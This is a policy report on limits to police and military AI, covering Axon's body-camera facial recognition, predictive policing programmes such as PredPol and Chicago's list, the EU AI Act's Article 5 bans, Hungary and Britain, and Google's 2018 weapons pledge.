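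In June 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It performed poorly in real conditions, and worse on women, young people and people of colour. The board wanted the technology to be far more accurate, and equally accurate across groups, before any police force used it. Members had begun to discuss whether police use could ever be right, but left that question open until the technology met those conditions.

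They had deliberately tested the idea on milder uses, such as identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence or finding suspects on a short "most wanted" list. Each turned out to be harder than it looked. Asking for the driver's consent would help, but people do not always feel free to refuse an officer. Most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, so a watchlist drawn from them would mostly catch people who pose little danger.

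The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, either for its cameras or for Axon Evidence, its online system for police files. The chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed only to a moratorium on sales. In a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, he said Axon would not be "commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time". Axon continued its laboratory research.

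In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far bigger plan to station such drones in schools and public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. It had never asked the board about this use. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

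Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they had always been "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but objected that it had now bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the drone project the same day, which the board's eight-to-four vote against it had not achieved. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

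### The Edmonton trial

In December 2025 Axon began testing live facial recognition on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The software looked for 6,341 people police had flagged as, for example, violent or armed, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. Officers did not learn of matches during their shifts, and staff reviewed the results later at the station, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Excelsior.

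In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that Axon was resuming work on facial recognition because the technology had become "significantly more accurate", oversight rules were clearer, and police wanted it. He called the trial field research and "not a launch", and chose a city outside the United States whose police already used facial recognition. He also promised human review of every match. He wrote both that Axon had "said no" in 2019 and that it had said "not yet", but only the second is accurate.

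Smith reasonably argues that a pause for poor accuracy should end when accuracy improves, and a small trial with delayed review is a cautious way to find out whether it has improved. But the board had also asked for evidence of benefits, and for a public, democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Axon also conceded to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle still affect all such systems, and can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman called on the company to publish its evaluations.

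The trial also came before the public decision. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. She said the trial needed her approval, and the police disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Axon would not name the supplier of the face-matching software. Documents that CBC News obtained identified it as Corsight AI, an Israeli company, and McLeod's review was still under way in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Axon's pause is over, although the company has kept to the letter of its 2019 statement because a trial is not a sale.

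### What the halts changed in the market

When Brad Smith announced that Microsoft would halt facial recognition sales to police, he acknowledged a weakness of the 2020 halts. He said that if responsible companies gave up the market to "those that are not prepared to take a stand", the country would be no better off, and only Congress could fix that (Prothom Alo, *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*).

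Specialist vendors kept selling. In January 2026, immigration agents in Minneapolis were using Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photographs taken from the internet. British forces buy mainly from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition. Edmonton's police had bought a tool from NEC for searching mugshots before they tried Axon's cameras. The NEC tool has hundreds of police customers, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*.

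The refusals by IBM, Microsoft and Amazon probably did little to reduce the number of facial recognition searches by police, although nobody has the figures to prove it. Microsoft had no police customers to lose, and a detective refused by Amazon could turn to a company with more experience of police work. Refusing also costs these companies far less revenue than it would cost Clearview, which sells little besides facial recognition.

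The body camera market is different because police forces have few suppliers to choose from and replacing thousands of cameras is expensive. Axon's main competitor, Motorola Solutions, says it could add facial recognition but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. Because neither company offered the feature and Microsoft refused the California request, North American police had no easy way to use live matching on body cameras for about six years. They could still use facial recognition on phones, as immigration agents now do. Motorola has not ruled out changing its policy, and a successful launch by Axon would give it a commercial reason to do so.

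The R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), by Logan Seacrest, makes the case to American sheriffs for AI in body cameras. It opens with a guard at a crowded county fair who hears a voice point out a possible match for a missing 15-year-old. Axon's board considered using facial recognition to find missing people in 2019 and thought it the most compelling use, but members were unsure whether the police should be the ones to hold the list of faces.

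## Predictive policing programmes that were ended

Many US police forces took up predictive policing in the early 2010s, and several of the best-known users had dropped it by the end of 2020. Unlike Microsoft, most of them made no promise about future use. They cancelled a contract or let a grant run out, and were free to start again. Santa Cruz, California, did draw a red line, three years after its police had stopped using the software.

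### How the forecasts worked

PredPol, a California company, sold the best-known place-based system. Its method came from the study of earthquakes, as Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) explain in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The software divides a police division into squares 150 metres across and takes in a year of crime reports, using only the type, place and time of each crime. It then gives every square a score with two parts. A background rate is high where police recorded many crimes over the year. On top of that, each recent crime adds some temporary risk, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, because burglars and car thieves often return to the same place. The formula for square n at time t is:

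λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the background rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. The number θ is how many further crimes each crime triggers on average, and ω is how fast the extra risk fades. At 4 a.m. each day the software re-estimated these numbers and ranked the squares. Officers received a map of the top 20 and went there when they had no calls to answer.

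In one Los Angeles division, 62 percent of the squares on the forecast map were still there 30 days later, compared with 3 percent of the squares that a human analyst picked. Much of the forecast therefore consisted of places with long-standing crime problems, which police had been mapping for years as "hotspots".

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built Chicago's Strategic Subject List for the police to rank people by risk. The 2013 version scored people by their links to homicide victims. Someone had a first-degree link if police had once arrested them together with a person who was later killed, and a second-degree link if one more co-arrest connected them to the victim. The model added up five years of links, giving recent ones more weight, and converted the total into a multiple of an ordinary resident's risk, capped at 500. Police staff then adjusted the ranking using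 their own intelligence and sent 426 names to district commanders, according to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016).

Later versions scored people on their own records, including their age at their latest arrest, how often they had been a victim of violence, and their arrests for violence or illegal weapons. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. The Chicago Office of Inspector General pointed out in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) that someone arrested for speeding could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not.

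### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month. The police have ten patrols, and because of lopsided old records they send six to North and four to South. Each patrol discovers five crimes a month, so the records show 30 in North and 20 in South. Software that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send six and four again next month, and the records will never show that the districts have the same amount of crime. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, all ten go to North and find 50 crimes. After two months the records show 80 crimes in North and 20 in South.

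*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who chooses between two areas each day, with odds set by the crimes already on record, and can record crime only in the area visited. The paper proves that if the areas have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, patrols end up going only to the second.

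Most crime data also includes reports from residents, who call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. Under their formula, with rates of 10 and 11 percent and half the weight on residents' reports, the quieter area gets 46.4 percent of patrols, when its fair share is 47.6 percent. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, it gets 27 percent, when its fair share is a third.

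The loop is therefore worst for crimes that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug offences. It is milder for burglary and car theft, which PredPol forecast in Los Angeles. Victims' reports aren't neutral either, because victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes, and some groups report more than others. Ensign and colleagues also found a way to remove the runaway effect by adjusting the input data. The loop is therefore a stronger argument against carelessly built systems than against all forecasting.

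### The evidence on accuracy and crime

The most favourable study is the field trial by Mohler and colleagues in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, officers received, at random, either PredPol's map or one drawn by a police analyst. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know there was a difference. In the division where the researchers could test accuracy without patrols affecting the results, the squares marked on PredPol's map contained 4.7 percent of the day's crimes, compared with 2.1 percent for the analyst's.

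The study's headline figure is a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, compared with an estimate of crime without any patrols in the squares. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website wrongly describes it as a comparison with the analysts' maps. Patrols based on those maps had an estimated effect about half as large, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two estimates, about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol with a standard error of nearly 0.7, could also have been due to chance. The trial shows that PredPol forecast crime better than the analysts did, but not whether it prevented more.

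Patrol time was not randomly assigned either. Officers visited the squares when they were free, and they have more free time on quiet days, so the link between patrols and low crime may partly be low crime leading to more patrols. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

The result in Plainfield, New Jersey, was much worse. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts for the city with crimes reported to police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 percent. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains that the test excluded the few places officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred the crime. Plainfield's was the only one of 38 police departments to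 supply enough patrol data for the test.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In the Los Angeles accuracy test, PredPol marked about 4,700 squares and 46 crimes occurred in them, so about 99 percent of its forecasts were wrong there too. Crime in one small square during one shift is rare, so a method can be twice as good as an analyst and still nearly always miss. Plainfield made this worse by using about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day during the period. The important question for policing is whether the squares were better targets than the places officers would have gone anyway, which Plainfield's hit rate doesn't measure.

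A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closer to answering it. In 2012 three police districts used the department's own forecasting model, and three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent property crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. RAND, a research organisation, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecasting districts. With only six districts the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the police did not follow the plan. They never held the monthly strategy meetings, and patrol hours fell by more than 60 percent over the trial. In the first four months, two of the forecasting districts had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts, but RAND could not tell whether the forecasts or the intensive patrols were responsible. Forecasting cost 6 to 10 percent less than the usual approach.

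Chicago's list had the worst results. Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. Being on the list did not change their chance of being shot or killed, and homicides in the city were already falling before it began. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year, three were on the list. People on it were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this rests on nine arrests. The list was meant partly to protect likely victims, but police told the researchers that officers looked through it for suspects after a shooting. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what else to do with the names.

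The list's developers said a later version was much better, and that 29 percent of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five.

### Why police forces stopped

Los Angeles police ran a person-based programme called LASER, in which each of 21 areas kept a bulletin of its top 12 "chronic offenders". Analysts gave people points for arrests, gang membership, parole or probation, and recent contacts with police, so a stop prompted by the list could raise that person's score. Campaigners packed a Police Commission hearing in 2018 and demanded a review, according to Courthouse News. The department suspended the bulletins that August. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), an audit published in March 2019 by the commission's inspector general, Mark Smith,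 found that 44 percent of the "chronic offenders" had at most one arrest for a violent crime, as reported in Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019). The police chief, Michel Moore, decided to end the programme a month later, according to Police Magazine (2019).

Smith also examined PredPol and could not measure its effect on crime, as MuckRock reported in *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. Moore still kept it for another year, then dropped it in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on the budget. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against PredPol for years, claimed a victory. Both accounts are plausible, because a chief who needs savings will look first at a contract that is unpopular and has no proven benefit.

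Chicago's programme probably ended mainly because the police lost their funding. The $3.8 million in federal grants for the models ran out in September 2019, and the police retired the scores on 1 November. They had made no plan to pay for the programme themselves and had never obtained the algorithm from the university, so they could not have continued alone. The inspector general also found that the scores were unreliable, because nobody had updated them between August 2016 and January 2019 and they counted arrests that never led to a conviction. The ACLU of Illinois pointed to years of public criticism and the study showing that the list did not work. The department told the inspector general that it might build something similar in future.

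Plainfield gave up PredPol because officers hardly used it. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the subscription money, $20,500 in the first year, might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme.

Santa Cruz became one of PredPol's first customers in 2011. A new police chief, Andy Mills, suspended the software in 2017, and in June 2020, a month after George Floyd's murder, the city council banned both predictive policing and facial recognition. Supporters of the ban argued mainly that the software sent police back to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, a problem that better accuracy alone would not solve. The police had already stopped using the software, so the ban took nothing away from them, and it has not been tested by a force that badly wants the tool back. New Orleans offers slightly stronger evidence that such bans can hold, because its ban on predictive policing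 survived the reversal of 2022.

### What continued

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had already bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Some customers lost interest in forecasts. When San Ramon, California, signed up with Geolitica, it chose the cheapest package, which let police pick patrol locations themselves.

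In 2020 Los Angeles replaced LASER and PredPol with Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which still used crime data to choose small areas for police attention. Both old programmes had drawn on a data platform from Palantir, a company that links separate databases so that police can search them together, and the department could end them without giving up the platform. Chicago kept the scheme in which police visit people they consider at risk and offer them social services. Officers can now choose whom to visit without a score, and someone they visit can face harsher charges if police arrest them again.

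Cancelling a city's contract also does not stop federal agencies from using predictive methods. In September 2026 Techdirt summarised an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial records and other data to pick out drivers. They passed the results to local police, who pulled over people not suspected of any specific crime. This is person-based prediction using financial records instead of arrest records.

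Police have reasonable arguments for keeping forecasts. Without a formula, they would send patrols according to officers' habits or analysts' hunches, which can carry the same biases and are harder to audit. Analysts in the Los Angeles trial spent up to two hours a day drawing maps that did worse than the software's. RAND thought that forecast maps could help forces with many new officers, who don't yet know the area. Supporters of person-based lists argue that a missed warning can lead to a death. Gilad (2026), in *The next policing revolution is preventing crime before it happens*, proposes centres that combine data from police, hospitals and city services to spot rising risks early, with human oversight.

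Experienced officers are often less impressed by the software. In Elgin, Illinois, many told their chief that its predictions were much like their own. False alarms can also do more than waste time. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed and approved an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime can do harm.

### Forecasting in Britain

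Kent Police tested PredPol early in 2013, and in the trial by Mohler and colleagues the software predicted crime better than the force's analyst in both districts. Kent dropped it in 2018. A senior officer said it had predicted crime well, but the force found it hard to show that the predictions had reduced crime. In 2020, Durham's police stopped using a tool that scored people's risk of reoffending, because keeping the model up to date took too much work. In 2024, the Metropolitan Police scrapped its Gangs Matrix, a scored list of suspected gang members, after years of criticism over racial bias. It introduced the Violence Harm Assessment to rank people thought likely to commit violence.

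Predictive policing continued in the UK despite these decisions. In 2025, Amnesty International UK counted 32 forces that had used place-based forecasting and 11 that had used person-based tools. Bedfordshire Police has been testing a Palantir platform that merges separate police records into single profiles. In August 2025 the government announced funding for a crime map of England and Wales, meant to show where crime is likely to happen. In January 2026 it promised a national centre for AI in policing.

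The most contested British project was the Ministry of Justice's "homicide prediction project", which used police and government data to look for people at greater risk of killing someone. The civil liberties group Statewatch published documents on it in April 2025, by which time the ministry had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry said that the project was only research into whether police data would improve the risk scores that prisons and probation officers already use, and that it covered only people with at least one conviction. But Statewatch said that the documents allowed the use of data about victims, and about people's mental health and self-harm.

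No British law specifically prohibits such a tool. The European Union's AI Act bans some person-based crime prediction, but it does not bind British police.

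## The European Union's prohibitions on police use of AI

The European Union put its red lines on police AI into law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans the uses that EU lawmakers considered unacceptable, and the bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two of them apply mainly to police. One covers software that predicts, solely from a profile of someone, that the person will commit a crime. The other covers live facial recognition in public places. Both bans have exceptions, and the rules on when police may scan faces live take up far more of Article 5 than the ban itself.

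### Predicting who will offend

The first ban covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how they will behave. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a tool must meet several conditions for the ban to apply.

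Most disputes are likely to be about the word "solely". Police may not use software to score how likely a man is to commit burglary from his age, address and debts alone, but if a witness saw his van outside a burgled house, a detective may use software to help weigh this against other evidence. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that software may support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the crime.

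Chicago's old scores, which used people's ages, arrests and history as victims, are a borderline case. They look like profiling, but a police force could reply that an arrest is a verifiable fact. That reply is probably weak, because the arrest concerns an old crime and the score predicts a new one. An annex to the Act gives it some support, though, by putting police tools that predict offending "not solely" from profiling in the high-risk category, which is legal but regulated. A force that adds another kind of evidence to the profile can argue that its tool is regulated rather than banned.

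The ban is also limited to predictions about people, so software like PredPol's, which ranked squares on a map, remains legal. Risk scores for companies and predictions of administrative offences that are not crimes are legal too.

### Live facial recognition in public

The second ban applies only to use. WilmerHale points out that the Act does not stop anyone from selling a live system or putting one into service. A separate clause goes further and prohibits both selling and using AI that builds facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet.

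Identification is "real-time" if the software captures a face, compares it and names the person without significant delay. Short delays also count, so that officers cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the Act sets no limit in minutes or hours. Searching footage of a march a week later is retrospective facial recognition, which the Act allows as a high-risk use. Officers may need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, though not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts linked to the offence.

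Other words in the clause narrow the prohibition further. "Remote" excludes checks in which the person takes part, such as a passport gate. Prisons and border checkpoints do not count as publicly accessible. A shop that scans its customers for its own purposes is not engaged in law enforcement, so data protection law applies instead.

Police may still scan faces live for three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces from the Act:

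- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The 16 offences include murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, but not ordinary burglary or shoplifting. Drug trafficking is common enough that police in a large city could probably name a suspect on any given day.

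Police may use live biometric identification only in a country that has passed a law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than the AI Act but not looser. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. It may scan only to confirm the identity of a specific person it is looking for, within limits of time and place. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use, and the decision is binding. In an emergency, officers can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output.

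The prohibition is a strict red line when police want to catch shoplifters or watch a protest, but in a kidnapping case it works more like a warrant requirement.

### Armed forces, spies and two member states

The AI Act does not apply to systems that a country uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The prohibitions in Article 5 do not cover military weapons, or a live camera network that an intelligence service uses only for national security. If police use the same network to look for a thief, the Act applies. Critics worry that a government could describe surveillance of a protest movement as national security. A court could reject that description, but only if someone found out about the surveillance and sued.

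According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, most of Article 5 rests on the EU's powers over the internal market, but the bans on police use rest on its data protection powers. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs in that area, so the bans on police use do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

### How the text narrowed

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban crime prediction, and its ban on live facial recognition already had three exceptions. Council of the EU slides from that year describe the proposed bans as "deliberately narrow", to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising faces in public. Campaign groups including EDRi and Access Now also pressed for wider bans, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article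 5, credits such groups with an important part in protecting fundamental rights.

In spring 2023, the draft AI Act still let police scan faces live where "strictly necessary", according to Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI practices* (2023). The European Parliament removed the exceptions on 14 June 2023, after voting down a centre-right attempt to keep them. In the negotiations that followed, member governments restored most of what Parliament had deleted.

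| Use by police | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned outright | Banned, with three exceptions and stricter approval |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, unless a judge approves a search over a serious crime already committed | Allowed as high-risk, with approval in some cases |
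| Predicting crime | Allowed as high-risk | Banned if based on profiling, including location or past offences | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |

The governments argued that police could not give up a tool that might find an abducted child or a terrorist on the run, and that the EU treaties left national security to them. France was especially keen to keep national security out of the Act. Members of Parliament who wanted a full ban replied that searching for one face with a camera means scanning everyone who passes, and that people who expect to be scanned may stay away from demonstrations. They also feared that once cities had installed the cameras, governments would find more reasons to use them.

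Both concerns are reasonable, and the final text does not resolve them. The law is much weaker than Parliament's position, but it adds a ban on some crime prediction and more conditions for live scanning to the Commission's proposal. Its exceptions were part of the original bargain, whereas Virginia and New Orleans weakened absolute rules after they had become law.

### The bans since February 2025

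The Commission published its guidelines two days after the bans took effect. They are meant to make authorities apply the bans consistently across the EU, but they are non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). A court could read "solely" or "without significant delay" differently from the Commission.

The penalties for breaking Article 5 took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how far its authorities can fine public bodies, including police forces. No penalty under Article 5 against a police force or a police supplier appears to have become public.

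In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act that would leave the two police bans unchanged but delay the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The delay would still affect police, because those rules are meant to govern retrospective facial recognition and the still-legal forms of crime prediction, which are not based "solely" on profiling or personality traits.

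### Hungary's facial recognition law

Hungary was the first serious test. On 18 March 2025 its parliament amended three laws, on assemblies, minor offences and facial recognition. The changes banned gatherings that breached a 2021 "child protection" law against portraying or promoting homosexuality to minors, and made attending them an offence. The obvious target was Budapest's annual Pride march. Organisers and participants risked fines of up to €500, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Bans LGBT Pride Events* (2025).

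Before the amendment, Hungarian police could use facial recognition for a minor offence only if the penalty included custody. The amendment allowed it for every minor offence, even jaywalking (Civic Space Watch, *Law bans Pride and expands facial recognition surveillance*). The authorities could also collect unpaid fines in the same way as taxes. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) told the UN's expert on freedom of assembly that people had no effective remedy.

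None of the AI Act's three exceptions covers marching in a banned parade, so Hungarian police would break Article 5 if they identified marchers live. If they filmed the march and searched the footage weeks later, the ban on live use would not apply, and opponents would have to rely on data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The distinction depends on what counts as a "significant delay", which the Act does not define. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, a legal analysis of the three amendments, concluded that they breached both the Charter and the AI Act.

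Seventeen governments, including Austria's, said they were "highly alarmed" and asked the Commission to use its full powers if Hungary did not change course (Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*). In October 2025, campaigners were still asking the EU to step in, this time before a Pride march in Pécs (EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025)).

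Marchers did more than regulators to defeat the law. About a quarter of a million people joined the banned Budapest march in 2025, and the police did not intervene. Viktor Orbán, the prime minister behind the law, lost power in 2026, and that year's march took place without restrictions. In April 2026, the EU's top court ruled that the relevant part of the child protection law was contrary to EU law. The ruling undermined the grounds for banning the march but did not settle when police may use facial recognition.

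The wider power outlasted Orbán's government. It was still law in June 2026, when six civil society groups asked the new government to restore the old limits and then consult the public on which offences justify facial recognition, according to the Hungarian weekly HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). On 13 October parliament repealed the ban on portraying or promoting homosexuality, but *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) does not list the facial recognition rule among the changes.

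### Live facial recognition in Britain

Britain has no law that specifically prohibits live facial recognition, and its police are using it more. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. London's Metropolitan Police also tested fixed cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past them and police made 173 arrests, about one per 2,700 people. The force plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, says policing will fail unless it can "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)).

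Some of those arrested were wanted for rape or kidnap, and the AI Act would also let police search for them with a judge's approval. Other British uses would probably be illegal in the EU. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 were apparently complying, and being on a register is not one of the EU's three grounds for a live search.

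The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, the figure is weak evidence of the cameras' effect.

On 4 November 2026 the UK government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police would have to believe that wanted people could be in an area before scanning it. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and an independent tester would have to check the software for bias. The Home Office concedes that the existing rules are a "patchwork". Its plan would regulate live scanning but not prohibit it for any class of offence. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the Metropolitan Police to stop live scanning until Parliament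 legislates.

### Why a low error rate still produces false alerts

Cambridgeshire Police first used live facial recognition in two six-hour operations in Peterborough in May and June 2026, and have defended the scans (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). The software compared 56,534 faces with watchlists of 579 and 577 people. It raised ten alerts, nine of which police confirmed, according to McMillan (2026, *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*).

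One false alert in 56,534 faces is an error rate below 0.002 percent. Yet one alert in ten was wrong. The two figures differ because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the list. If f is the share of passers-by whom the software wrongly flags, and w is the share whom it correctly flags, then the proportion of alerts that are false is:

f / (f + w)

In Peterborough, f was 1 in 56,534 and w was 9 in 56,534, so 1/10 of alerts were false. If the police moved the same cameras to a street where a tenth as many wanted people walked past, 53 percent of alerts would be false, even with the software just as accurate. With a hundredth as many, 92 percent would be false.

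One false alert is too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, only about 2 percent of alerts in Peterborough would have been false, but about two-thirds would still be false on the street with a hundredth as many wanted people.

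Live facial recognition can find few wanted people. In a trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but the technology produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

A false alert does not necessarily lead to an arrest, because an officer compares the two images before approaching anyone. But that check can fail. Big Brother Watch cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match.

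Longer watchlists also produce more false alerts. The list in Axon's Edmonton trial had 7,065 names, about 12 times as many as Peterborough's. At the same error rate per comparison, the software would wrongly flag roughly 12 times as many people in the same crowd, though it would also find more of the people police were looking for. Police can reduce false alerts by setting a stricter match threshold, but then they miss more of the people on the list.

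## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

The European Union exempted military systems from its AI Act, so limits on AI in war have come mostly from armed forces and the companies that supply them. Google set the best-known company limit in June 2018, when it responded to employee protests against a Pentagon contract by promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons. It deleted the promise from its published principles in February 2025.

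### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google joined that September under an 18-month contract that let the Pentagon use Google's software on the footage. Gizmodo, a technology news site, revealed the work in March 2018. Google described it as "non-offensive", but Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) pointed out in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that software for interpreting drone video could also improve the targeting of strikes.

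By early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to The Washington Times (2018). They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". That month Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, Fortune (2018) reported. About a dozen employees resigned, and the letter eventually drew more than 4,000 signatures.

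On 1 June Greene announced that Google would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The protesters had won an end to Google's involvement, though not the early cancellation they had demanded, and the contract was worth only a few million dollars. Palantir took over the work, and Maven has since become a far larger programme, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

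### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google listed weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". It also ruled out technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and any whose purpose was contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google would still build other technologies with a material risk of harm where it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".

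Google also listed military work that it would continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It said it wanted more of this work.

The pledge was much narrower than the policy the staff had asked for. It might not even have prohibited Maven, because Google could argue that the principal purpose of analysing drone video was to see what was on the ground. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline of *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The surveillance clause was vaguer, since Google did not specify which international norms it meant. Google alone decided what the pledge covered, and it had reserved the right to adapt its approach over time.

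### Cloud contracts under the pledge

At first Google passed up business partly because of the principles. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some required government certifications.

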